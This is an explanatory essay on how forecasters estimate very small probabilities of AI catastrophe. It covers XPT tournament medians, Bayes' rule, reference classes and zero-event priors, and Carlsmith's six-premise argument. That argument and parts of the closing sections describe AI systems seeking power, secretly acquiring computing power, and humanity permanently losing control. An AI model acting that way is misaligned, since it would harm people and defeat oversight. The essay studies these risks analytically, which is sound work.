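# Estimating very small probabilities of AI catastrophe: choosing priors and reading forecasting track records

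## What is being estimated and how the numbers are expressed

People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe are putting a number on something that has never happened. AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and users of prediction websites have all tried, and their answers run from about one in a thousand to more than one in five. Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent June to October of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to talk each other round. The median superforecaster there gave AI-caused human extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median domain expert gave it 3%, according to the account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers. (The median is the middle answer: half the group went higher and half lower.)

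The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting on hard questions, organised the XPT and has since run several follow-ups. FRI uses "domain experts" to mean people it recruited for their knowledge of a risk, whatever their skill at forecasting. Superforecasters are people who came out at the top in earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits them with accuracy over short horizons, which has mostly meant questions on geopolitics and economics that resolve within about two years. A forecast to 2100 is far outside that record. Good Judgment Inc. awards the official superforecaster label, but researchers use the word a little more loosely. Of the eight “superforecasters” who took part in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), seven had the official label.

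A probability of 0.38% is about 1 in 263, and 3% is about 1 in 33. The second is about eight times the first, which is easy to miss because both percentages look small.

### Priors, odds and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability someone assigns before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Priors often come from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases (the reference class). For example, an insurer who knows only a driver's age starts from the accident rate of drivers of that age. For AI catastrophe there are no past cases to count, so even people who agree about AI can disagree about which reference class to use.

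Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a prior. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. If researchers then observe behaviour in AI systems that is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds triple to 3 to 99, and the probability becomes 3/102, or about 2.9%.

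For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 roughly triples the probability. It raises 0.01% to about 0.03%, but 50% only to 75%. Four independent findings of the same strength would multiply the odds by 81 and raise a 1% prior to 45%, but four findings with a common cause may be worth little more than one.

Moving from a probability of 0.38% to 3% takes fairly modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 8. But if two people start with odds that differ by a factor of 8 and interpret all new evidence the same way, their odds will always differ by that factor, so the choice of prior can matter more than any evidence that follows.

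### Which event

In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely exchange "p(doom)" estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Such estimates usually come without a definition of doom, and the choice of definition can change the number more than any argument about AI does.

For the XPT, FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. It defined extinction as humanity dying out or the global population falling below 5,000. Forecasters gave the probability that AI would cause each of these by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

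Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet the five-year limit. The 5,000 threshold is also demanding. XPT participants who argued for low probabilities of extinction stressed the logistics of killing nearly everyone, and the millions of people who live so remotely that an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. These are decent arguments against extinction, but they are much weaker against the death of one person in ten, and they barely apply to a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them.

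The term "existential catastrophe" covers that last outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he put the chance of one from AI at 10% by 2120. Hadshar compares this with the XPT's 0.38% but warns that Ord's event is broader and his date later. The claim that Ord's event is broader is itself contestable. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another kind of entity, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have whatever made humans morally special. On her account, a future could count as extinction in the XPT without being an existential catastrophe.

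Other researchers use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran the study with 272 participants from 37 countries. The XPT's domain experts gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a median probability of 0.35%. The XPT's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths, and a purely financial loss would not count, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

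Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, show how much wording matters even within a single platform. In late 2025 its forecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 (jzima, 2017) and a 35% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They also gave 2% to *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), which is higher than their forecast for extinction from all causes. Both forecasts could be right, since a population of a few thousand would be below 5000 but not extinct. More likely, the gap reflects different people answering each question, which is a reason not to read much into a difference between 1% and 2%.

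The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2023 follow-up study changed both the event and the date. It brought 11 people sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, into a long discussion with 11 domain experts who were worried about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' final median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%, a factor of about 208 in odds. Both groups also forecast the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported wellbeing. Their medians were 30% and 40% respectively, a factor of about 1.6 in odds. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the first gap does not measure how divided people are in general. Because the event and the time horizon both changed, readers cannot tell from these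 medians which change narrowed the gap.

### By when

Comparing forecasts with different end dates requires a yearly rate. If the chance of the event in any one year is r, and the same every year, the chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − r)^T. The cumulative probability is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − r)^T

and, going the other way, r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). When P is small, dividing P by T gives nearly the same answer. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 0.38% comes to about 0.005% a year and 3% to about 0.039% a year. The same formula puts Ord's 10% on the XPT's horizon: ending his century in 2100 rather than 2120 lowers it only to about 8%. The later date explains very little of his distance from the superforecasters.

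All of this assumes a constant hazard. That is reasonable for asteroids, because the risk of an impact is about the same every year, but doubtful for a technology that people are still developing. Systems too weak to kill a tenth of humanity add almost nothing to this year's risk. The hazard should rise as systems become more capable, and it might fall later if people learn to control them. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) therefore separates risks that recur every year from risks that attach to a one-time event, such as the invention of a particular technology, and reports a risk per event alongside its 10-year and 50-year figures.

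The XPT forecasters did not assume a constant hazard either. Their median extinction forecasts for 2030 and 2050 were 0.0001% and 0.03% among superforecasters, and 0.02% and 1.1% among domain experts. Taken with the forecasts for 2100, these imply the following average yearly rates:

| Period | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–2030 | 0.0000125% | 0.0025% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.0015% | 0.054% |
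| 2050–2100 | 0.007% | 0.039% |

The superforecasters' rate is more than 500 times higher after 2050 than before 2030. The experts' rate peaks between 2030 and 2050 and then falls. These rates come from differences between medians, so they describe each group only loosely and may not match any one member's forecast. A yearly average helps in comparing forecasts with different end dates, but it is a poor guide to the next five years. Applying the superforecasters' average of 0.005% a year to the years before 2030 gives about 0.04%, some 390 times their forecast for 2030.

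### Conditional on what

If the danger attaches to the arrival of a technology, it makes sense to split the estimate in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives in time) × P(catastrophe, given that it arrives)

This leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI. Two people can agree on the second factor and still give very different totals because one expects advanced AI much later, or not at all.

FRI tested this in a survey after the XPT. It told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning roughly AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Dividing each group's first median by its second suggests that the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a chance of at most about 22%, and the experts at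 most about 33%. This inference is rough because group medians need not be consistent with each other in the way one person's probabilities should be, and because the follow-up question was about extinction in general, with no mention of AI as the cause or of the 5,000 threshold. Still, different expectations about AGI seem to explain only part of the gap between the groups, since the experts' median was six times the superforecasters' even when both assumed AGI would arrive.

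Extending the horizon to 2200, while still assuming AGI arrives by 2070, raised the superforecasters' median from 1% to 3% and the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts evidently placed most of the risk in the first decades after AGI, while the superforecasters spread it over a longer period.

In the 2023 study, expectations about the timing of AI explained even less of the disagreement. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group, yet the two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by more than a factor of 100.

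A conditional question can set its deadline relative to an event instead of a calendar date. The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) counts from the arrival of AGI, and its 142 forecasters put the probability at 2% in October 2025. The condition can also concern mitigation rather than technology. When the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assumed pragmatic mitigations instead of business as usual, the number of risks they put above 10% dropped from 18 to five. Quoting one of these figures without its condition overstates or understates the risk by however much the condition matters.

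### Scoring a forecast

Once an event has happened or failed to happen, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a measure of accuracy. Write p for the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared error:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred:

Log score = −[o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)]

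Lower Brier and log scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not; the log scores are 0.36 and 1.20. Some researchers add up the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles every Brier score, so Brier scores from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies use the same version.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

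The Brier score penalises a confident mistake by at most 1, while the log score's penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. The log score is also related to Bayes' rule. If one forecaster gave 70% to an event and another gave 35%, and it happens, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of trusting the first.

If the event does not occur, both rules give forecasts of 0.38% and 3% nearly the same score, and neither rule can be applied until a question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The earliest of the AI extinction and catastrophe questions runs to 2030.

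## Choosing a starting prior from historical frequencies

None of the AI extinction or catastrophe questions has resolved, so anyone judging the answers needs a starting number from another source, usually history. An analyst picks a reference class, counts the cases in it and the number that ended badly, applies some rule if none did, and converts the result to the period in question. For AI extinction, these choices can change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

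The argument for starting this way comes from research on judgement. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites a 1993 essay by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo on the "outside view", which means forecasting from a record of similar cases. They thought it much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case at hand, as long as people apply both methods with equal skill. He also cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust. This evidence comes from problems where people could observe the results, and there is no way to check that the method works as well for human extinction. (The alternative, building an estimate from the premises of an argument, has problems of its own.)

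### Reference classes for AI extinction

Freitas-Groff's 2023 study puts the probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Most of the underlying figures cover the 50 years after such a system appears, so using them as forecasts for 2070 assumes that it appears very soon. Anyone who doubts that assumption would need to multiply these figures by the probability that the system appears that soon.

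The table gives his 50-year extinction estimates for four reference classes. He weighted the means by how relevant he thought each entry was.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
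| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, which is also the analogy that people worried about AI use most. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and he found no sign that the other seven had driven anything extinct. Averaging over the great apes lowers the figure from 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over the roughly 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%. The same extinctions give different figures depending on whether the class is humans, great apes or primates, and nothing in the fossil record determines which class to use.

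Converting these figures to a 50-year period is difficult because humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna. Freitas-Groff takes a middle value between the results of two assumptions. If AGI acts at the speed of a biological species, the human record implies roughly zero extinctions in the first 50 years. If the amount of computation is what matters, future computers could do as much within 50 years as all human brains had done by the time of those extinctions, so all the extinctions would fall within that period. The resulting mean is 6.69% in his summary and 8.24% in his detailed section, which gives some idea of how rough the estimate is. He has no firm view on whether it is too high or too low. It could be too low because AGI might exceed humans by more than humans exceed other animals, or too high because humans get to design AGI, whereas the megafauna did not design humans.

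Known extinction threats, which include asteroids, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war and biological weapons, produce by far the lowest estimates. The highest of these estimates, 0.056% over 50 years, comes from extrapolating the death tolls of past bioterrorist attacks up to 8 billion. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the risk from AGI, because a system pursuing a goal might seek out survivors, unlike an asteroid. He also argues that AGI perhaps deserves a lower number, because scientists have vetted the known threats fairly well, whereas the threat from AGI rests mostly on intuitive arguments.

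Product defects are a less convincing reference class, and Freitas-Groff ranks them as his second-least informative. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years of production, and 8.2% for faults that could kill someone. Drug companies withdraw 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. Counting users' deaths instead of recalls lowers the estimates to as little as one in five billion. Freitas-Groff ranks an extrapolation from recorded AI incidents last, and none of the statistical distributions he tried for it passed a test of fit.

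The average across all the classes depends on how they are combined. It is 3.75% using arithmetic means and 0.032% using geometric means of the odds. The arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest entries, while a single very low entry can greatly reduce the geometric mean. For example, two classes at 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of about 0.1%. An entry of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3% both lie between 0.032% and 3.75%, so we can't use his averages to determine which group started from a better prior.

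Freitas-Groff calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise" and doesn't recommend treating his priors as final. His separate estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control range from 5% to 60%, and he expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall between those estimates and his estimates for extinction.

### When nothing in the class has happened

For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. His published figures imply that he found 81, none of which caused human extinction. Dividing 0 by 81 gives a rate of zero, which would mean that the 82nd invention carries no risk.

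The standard way round this is to assume a prior over the unknown rate p and update it on the record. Statisticians usually choose a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After k occurrences in n cases, the expected rate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen *a* occurrences and *b* non-occurrences. Laplace's rule of succession sets both to 1, which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, which sets both to 0.5 and puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. With no occurrences, his formula simplifies to 1/(2 + 2*n*).

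| Assumed prior | Expected rate before any evidence | After 81 inventions without extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 1), Laplace's rule | 50% | 1/83 = 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 0.5/82 = 0.61% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 0.99% | 0.01/82.01 = 0.012% |

Every row uses the same history, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 100. When there are no occurrences and many cases, the expected rate is close to a/n, where n is the number of cases in the record and a is a parameter of the prior that the analyst chooses. Doubling a roughly doubles the estimate, however long the record is.

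Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both start by giving the first threatening invention in history a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. This is absurd, and Freitas-Groff expects his own result to be too high because of it. Beta(0.01, 1) starts at about 1%, which sounds more sensible, but it does so by putting 79% of its weight on rates below one in ten billion and only about 4.5% on rates above 1%. That would suit someone who thinks fears about new inventions are almost certainly baseless, with a small chance that they are very serious. This is a strong opinion to hold before looking at the evidence, and the 0.012% estimate depends on it.

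Even without a prior, the historical record makes high extinction rates implausible. If each threatening invention had more than a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 81 of them would be below 1%. But the record is much less useful for distinguishing between low rates. The chance of surviving all 81 is 44% at a rate of 1% and 99% at a rate of 0.01%, a likelihood ratio of only 2.2.

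The count is also open to dispute. When Freitas-Groff grouped similar inventions, he had about nine categories instead of 81 inventions, and the Jeffreys estimate rose from 0.61% to 5%. He also used the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed threatening in their time. This gave him about seven inventions and an estimate of 6.3%.

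The time period, however, hardly matters. His 10-year estimate for individual inventions is 0.54%, nearly as high as the 50-year one, whereas a constant yearly risk would make it about a fifth as large. The method assigns the risk to each invention rather than to each year, and a shorter period seems to change only how many recent inventions are old enough to count.

### Counting smaller catastrophes

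Counting lesser catastrophes largely avoids the problem of zeros, because many have occurred, whereas extinction never has. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of those 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

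Steinhardt uses data only from 1500 onward because he doesn't trust the earlier record. The rate of catastrophes appears to rise in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. The rate probably appears to rise because people recorded more of the catastrophes that occurred.

Steinhardt bases his estimate for events that kill 10% of humanity on a pattern in the data. Above the 1% threshold, catastrophes that are ten times deadlier are about ten times rarer, which gives a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. That amounts to roughly one such event since 1500, so the estimate depends more on the pattern than on the count. The pattern fails for smaller events, since it predicts that catastrophes killing 0.1% of humanity happen in 20% of years and the observed figure is 8%. Steinhardt suggests that people under-reported the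 smaller ones or that the true distribution has a different shape.

If the chance of losing a tenth of humanity were a constant 0.2% a year, the chance of it happening at least once between 2022 and 2100 would be about 14%. The Metaculus forecast of 35% for a population fall of that size is well above this base rate, though the two definitions differ a little.

Steinhardt notes that no technology has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale, so AI being a new technology shouldn't raise the estimate much by itself. He attributes the events on his lists to large natural events, organisms that copy themselves and spread among victims who have no defences, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can also copy themselves and adapt quickly, and he expects that developers could train them to coordinate in larger groups than humans can. He therefore adds 10 percentage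 points for AI to the 5% base rate over 25 years, which means two-thirds of his 15% total comes from a judgement about AI rather than from history.

Steinhardt also leaves open whether years are the right unit for measuring how often catastrophes occur. World GDP doubled as many times between 1900 and the 2020s as it did between the year 0 and 1900. If catastrophes keep pace with economic growth, there should be many more per decade now than in the past. He sees no sign of this in his data so far. Nine of the famines on his list fall in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second, and the number of major wars fell from five to one.

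### How long humans have already lasted

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to bound the yearly rate of extinction. If that rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they are almost certain that the true rate is lower. At a rate of 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so they think the true rate is likely to be lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, tightens the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

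Over the period from 2022 to 2100, these rates come to 0.56%, 0.09% and 0.009%. They are upper bounds on the risk, so an analyst who uses one as a best guess is overestimating. Rates for similar animals are consistent with the two bounds based on *Homo sapiens* alone. The highest fossil-record estimate for a typical mammal species is about 1.8 extinctions per million years, or roughly 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well below the 1 in 87,000 bound, but somewhat above the 1 in 870,000 bound from counting the whole genus.

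The bound is also a useful check on Steinhardt's pattern. Extending his line from events that kill 10% of humanity to events that kill everyone would give an extinction rate of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years is e^(−40), effectively zero. The pattern must therefore stop holding somewhere before 100%, unless modern conditions have made extinction far more likely than it was for most of human history.

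The bound doesn't limit the risk from AI, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since early humans faced them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say this themselves, and they name artificial general intelligence among the future risks that people should be cautious about dismissing. As an example of a modern risk that could exceed the bound, they cite President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times the annual ceiling of 1 in 14,000. Natural hazards may also have become more dangerous. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a warning by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the estimate ignores how old threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation.

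The AI forecasts are unusually high by comparison. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% is about four times the 0.09% that would be a likely ceiling for all natural causes of extinction combined.

### Would anyone be left to count?

If one of the 81 inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be around to compile the list. The 200,000 years of survival have the same problem, because any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived so far, however dangerous that past was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. This effect suggests that historical records make catastrophes look rarer than they are.

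*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model and defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter". The arithmetic is easy to see in a simple case. Suppose a catastrophe strikes a planet's past with probability P, and intelligent observers still emerge after it with probability Q, compared with certainty if it never happens. Among the planets that have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

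PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this share is about 9%. Observers who treated their own planets as a fair sample would therefore estimate the risk at 9% when it was 50%. If Q is zero, they would never find a catastrophe in their planet's past, whatever the value of P. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies this reasoning to disasters that would destroy the Earth, such as a black hole that swallows it, and proposes an upper bound that avoids the bias.

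Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the effect could distort their own result. They added to their model the event of a species becoming able to study its past, and calculated the likelihood of each extinction rate given that this event had happened. In the simplest version, the event has the same chance of happening each year. Even if it would normally take billions of years, their bounds change by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that reach this stage do so quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, species that became able to study their past would find about 1,000 years of history, and almost never 200,000.

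The bias is severe only if it is practically impossible for observers to appear early. If observers always took exactly 195,000 years to appear, only the last 5,000 years of survival would provide any information about extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, noting that some African communities were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before the same behaviour became widespread in Europe. Their check against other mammals is also less affected by the bias, because the extinction of an ancient rodent species, for example, had little bearing on whether humans would later exist to study it.

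Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, grants that there are histories nobody could observe, but argues that this doesn't bias estimates of catastrophic risk based on the historical record.

The estimate depends heavily on whether survival counts as evidence. If humanity had a 1% chance of surviving to the present under one hypothesis and a 99% chance under another, an analyst who treats survival as ordinary evidence will favour the safer hypothesis by 99 to 1. An analyst who takes survival as given, because there would otherwise be no analyst, learns nothing from it. For the 81 inventions, taking survival as given would leave the Jeffreys prior at 50%, however long the record became. This seems like a good reason to doubt the strong version of the argument. Survivor selection also matters less for modern dangers than for ancient ones. Freitas-Groff considers nuclear weapons,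 engineered pathogens and other human-made threats too recent for it to have much influence on estimates of them.

### Arguing over the class

A more common complaint is that anyone can find a reference class to support what they already believe. Someone who wants a low number can compare AI to cars and factory equipment, which have never killed more than a small fraction of humanity, while someone who wants a high number can point to the extinction of the mammoths. Freitas-Groff calls this "reference-class tennis", but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which classes a high or low answer depends on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this reply and claim that no suitable reference class exists.

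A reference class is most useful when we also know why the outcome happened. Steinhardt notes that predators rarely exterminate their prey, because prey evolve defences and a predator that kills too much of its food starves. Extinctions usually happen when a species hasn't adapted to a newcomer and the newcomer doesn't depend on it for survival. Today's AI systems depend on people to build chips and run power stations, but systems that could run the whole supply chain themselves would not. This explanation is more useful than the 6.69% figure because analysts can use it to decide what to watch for.

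In the post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, complains that people invoke the outside view to end discussions. Because the outside view is supposed to feel unintuitive, they can dismiss any specific objection as the inside reasoning it was meant to replace. Freitas-Groff answers that people should start the conversation with a reference class and then update on the arguments using odds.

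Adjusting a historical base rate for the arguments about AI risk is sensible, but the final estimate then depends heavily on how strong those arguments seem. A person who starts at 0.03% and thinks the arguments are 100 times more likely to look this convincing if the danger is real than if it isn't will end up at about 3%. The starting point, which comes from the reference class, may also be off by a factor of 100.

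### What quiet years can tell us

One argument against assigning precise probabilities to unprecedented catastrophes is that the evidence available beforehand barely distinguishes between the competing models. Even perfectly rational people who start with different priors may therefore never converge on an estimate, although observing the same world should normally bring their estimates together over time.

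It is easy to check for quiet years. Suppose one analyst thinks the yearly hazard is 0.1% and another thinks it is 0.001%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio between their views is

(0.999 / 0.99999)^10 ≈ 0.99

An observer who began by giving the two views equal odds would move from 50% to about 49.8% on the higher hazard, and would need around 2,300 quiet years to favour the lower hazard by ten to one. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence for the lower hazard. It is no evidence at all if both analysts think the danger begins only when AI systems reach some level of ability that they don't have yet, because both then give the quiet years before that point a probability of 1, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1.

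Other evidence can be difficult to use because people disagree about whether it raises or lowers the probability of catastrophe. If a new AI model finds thousands of security holes in widely used software, one person sees a dangerous capability and another sees a tool for fixing them. Their estimates may end up further apart than before. Preferring simple hypotheses doesn't resolve the disagreement, because people also disagree about what is simple. Someone who thinks in terms of systems pursuing goals needs few assumptions to predict losing control of a powerful one, while someone who thinks in terms of institutions adapting to new technology finds it simpler to predict that they will adapt again. Another problem arises when an outcome is defined as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, so analysts who agreed about every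 event up to some date could still classify the same future differently.

People can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that has no precedent. On a planet that had never suffered an impact, they could still work out what a Moon-sized object heading towards them would do. Freitas-Groff's figures, which come from Ord, put the chance of Earth being hit by an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres at about 1 in 1.5 million a year in an average century and 1 in 150 million a year in the current one. Astronomers reached the lower figure without observing any such impact. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe the monitoring behind estimates like these, which has identified the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across. Astronomers agree on how gravity works, so they all update their estimates in the same way when observations show that an asteroid will miss.

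AI researchers don't have an agreed mechanism like that, and their estimates depend heavily on which model they favour. But evidence short of a catastrophe could still change those estimates. Rival models may both predict years without a catastrophe, yet make different predictions about how AI systems behave in tests or whether attempts to control them succeed. People who disagree could settle in advance on warning signs and how much each would change their estimates. If both sides agreed that an AI system secretly acquiring large amounts of computing power would triple the odds of catastrophe, seeing this happen would raise both estimates, and watching closely for years without seeing it would lower them.

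## Estimating the risk from an argument that may be wrong

The other way to get a number is to begin with an explanation of how the catastrophe would happen. The analyst splits it into steps, gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A base rate is still useful as a check on the product.

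### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true:

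1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. This is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. He expects controlling a system's objectives to be difficult, but developers can also limit what it is able to do, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems.
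4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Smaller failures might prompt people to act first, but he is pessimistic about getting every developer to be careful.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so there is a lot of room for people to recover after premise 4.
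6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95%. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this one very much.

The product is 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. The estimate doesn't cover other AI catastrophes, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

No single premise matters very much. Changing one of the 40% figures to 30% or 50% moves the product to 3.9% or 6.4%, and a ten-point change in any other premise moves it less. But if all six move ten points in the same direction (with the last capped at 100%), the product is 1.6% or 12.7%, almost a factor of eight apart. This is a realistic worry because someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave about 1% and 40%, and he admits that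 his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping his other four figures gives 9.9%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he describes himself as "substantially more worried" about misaligned AI than is typical at the AI company he was joining.

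### What the reviewers changed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the same six probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects twelve public responses, with overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%. Half of the reviewers gave 2% or less. Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters the same questions, and their median overall probability was 1%.

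The table shows some of the answers. The product column gives the probabilities of the six premises multiplied together, and the last column gives the total that each reviewer (or the superforecasters as a group) stated.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
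| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
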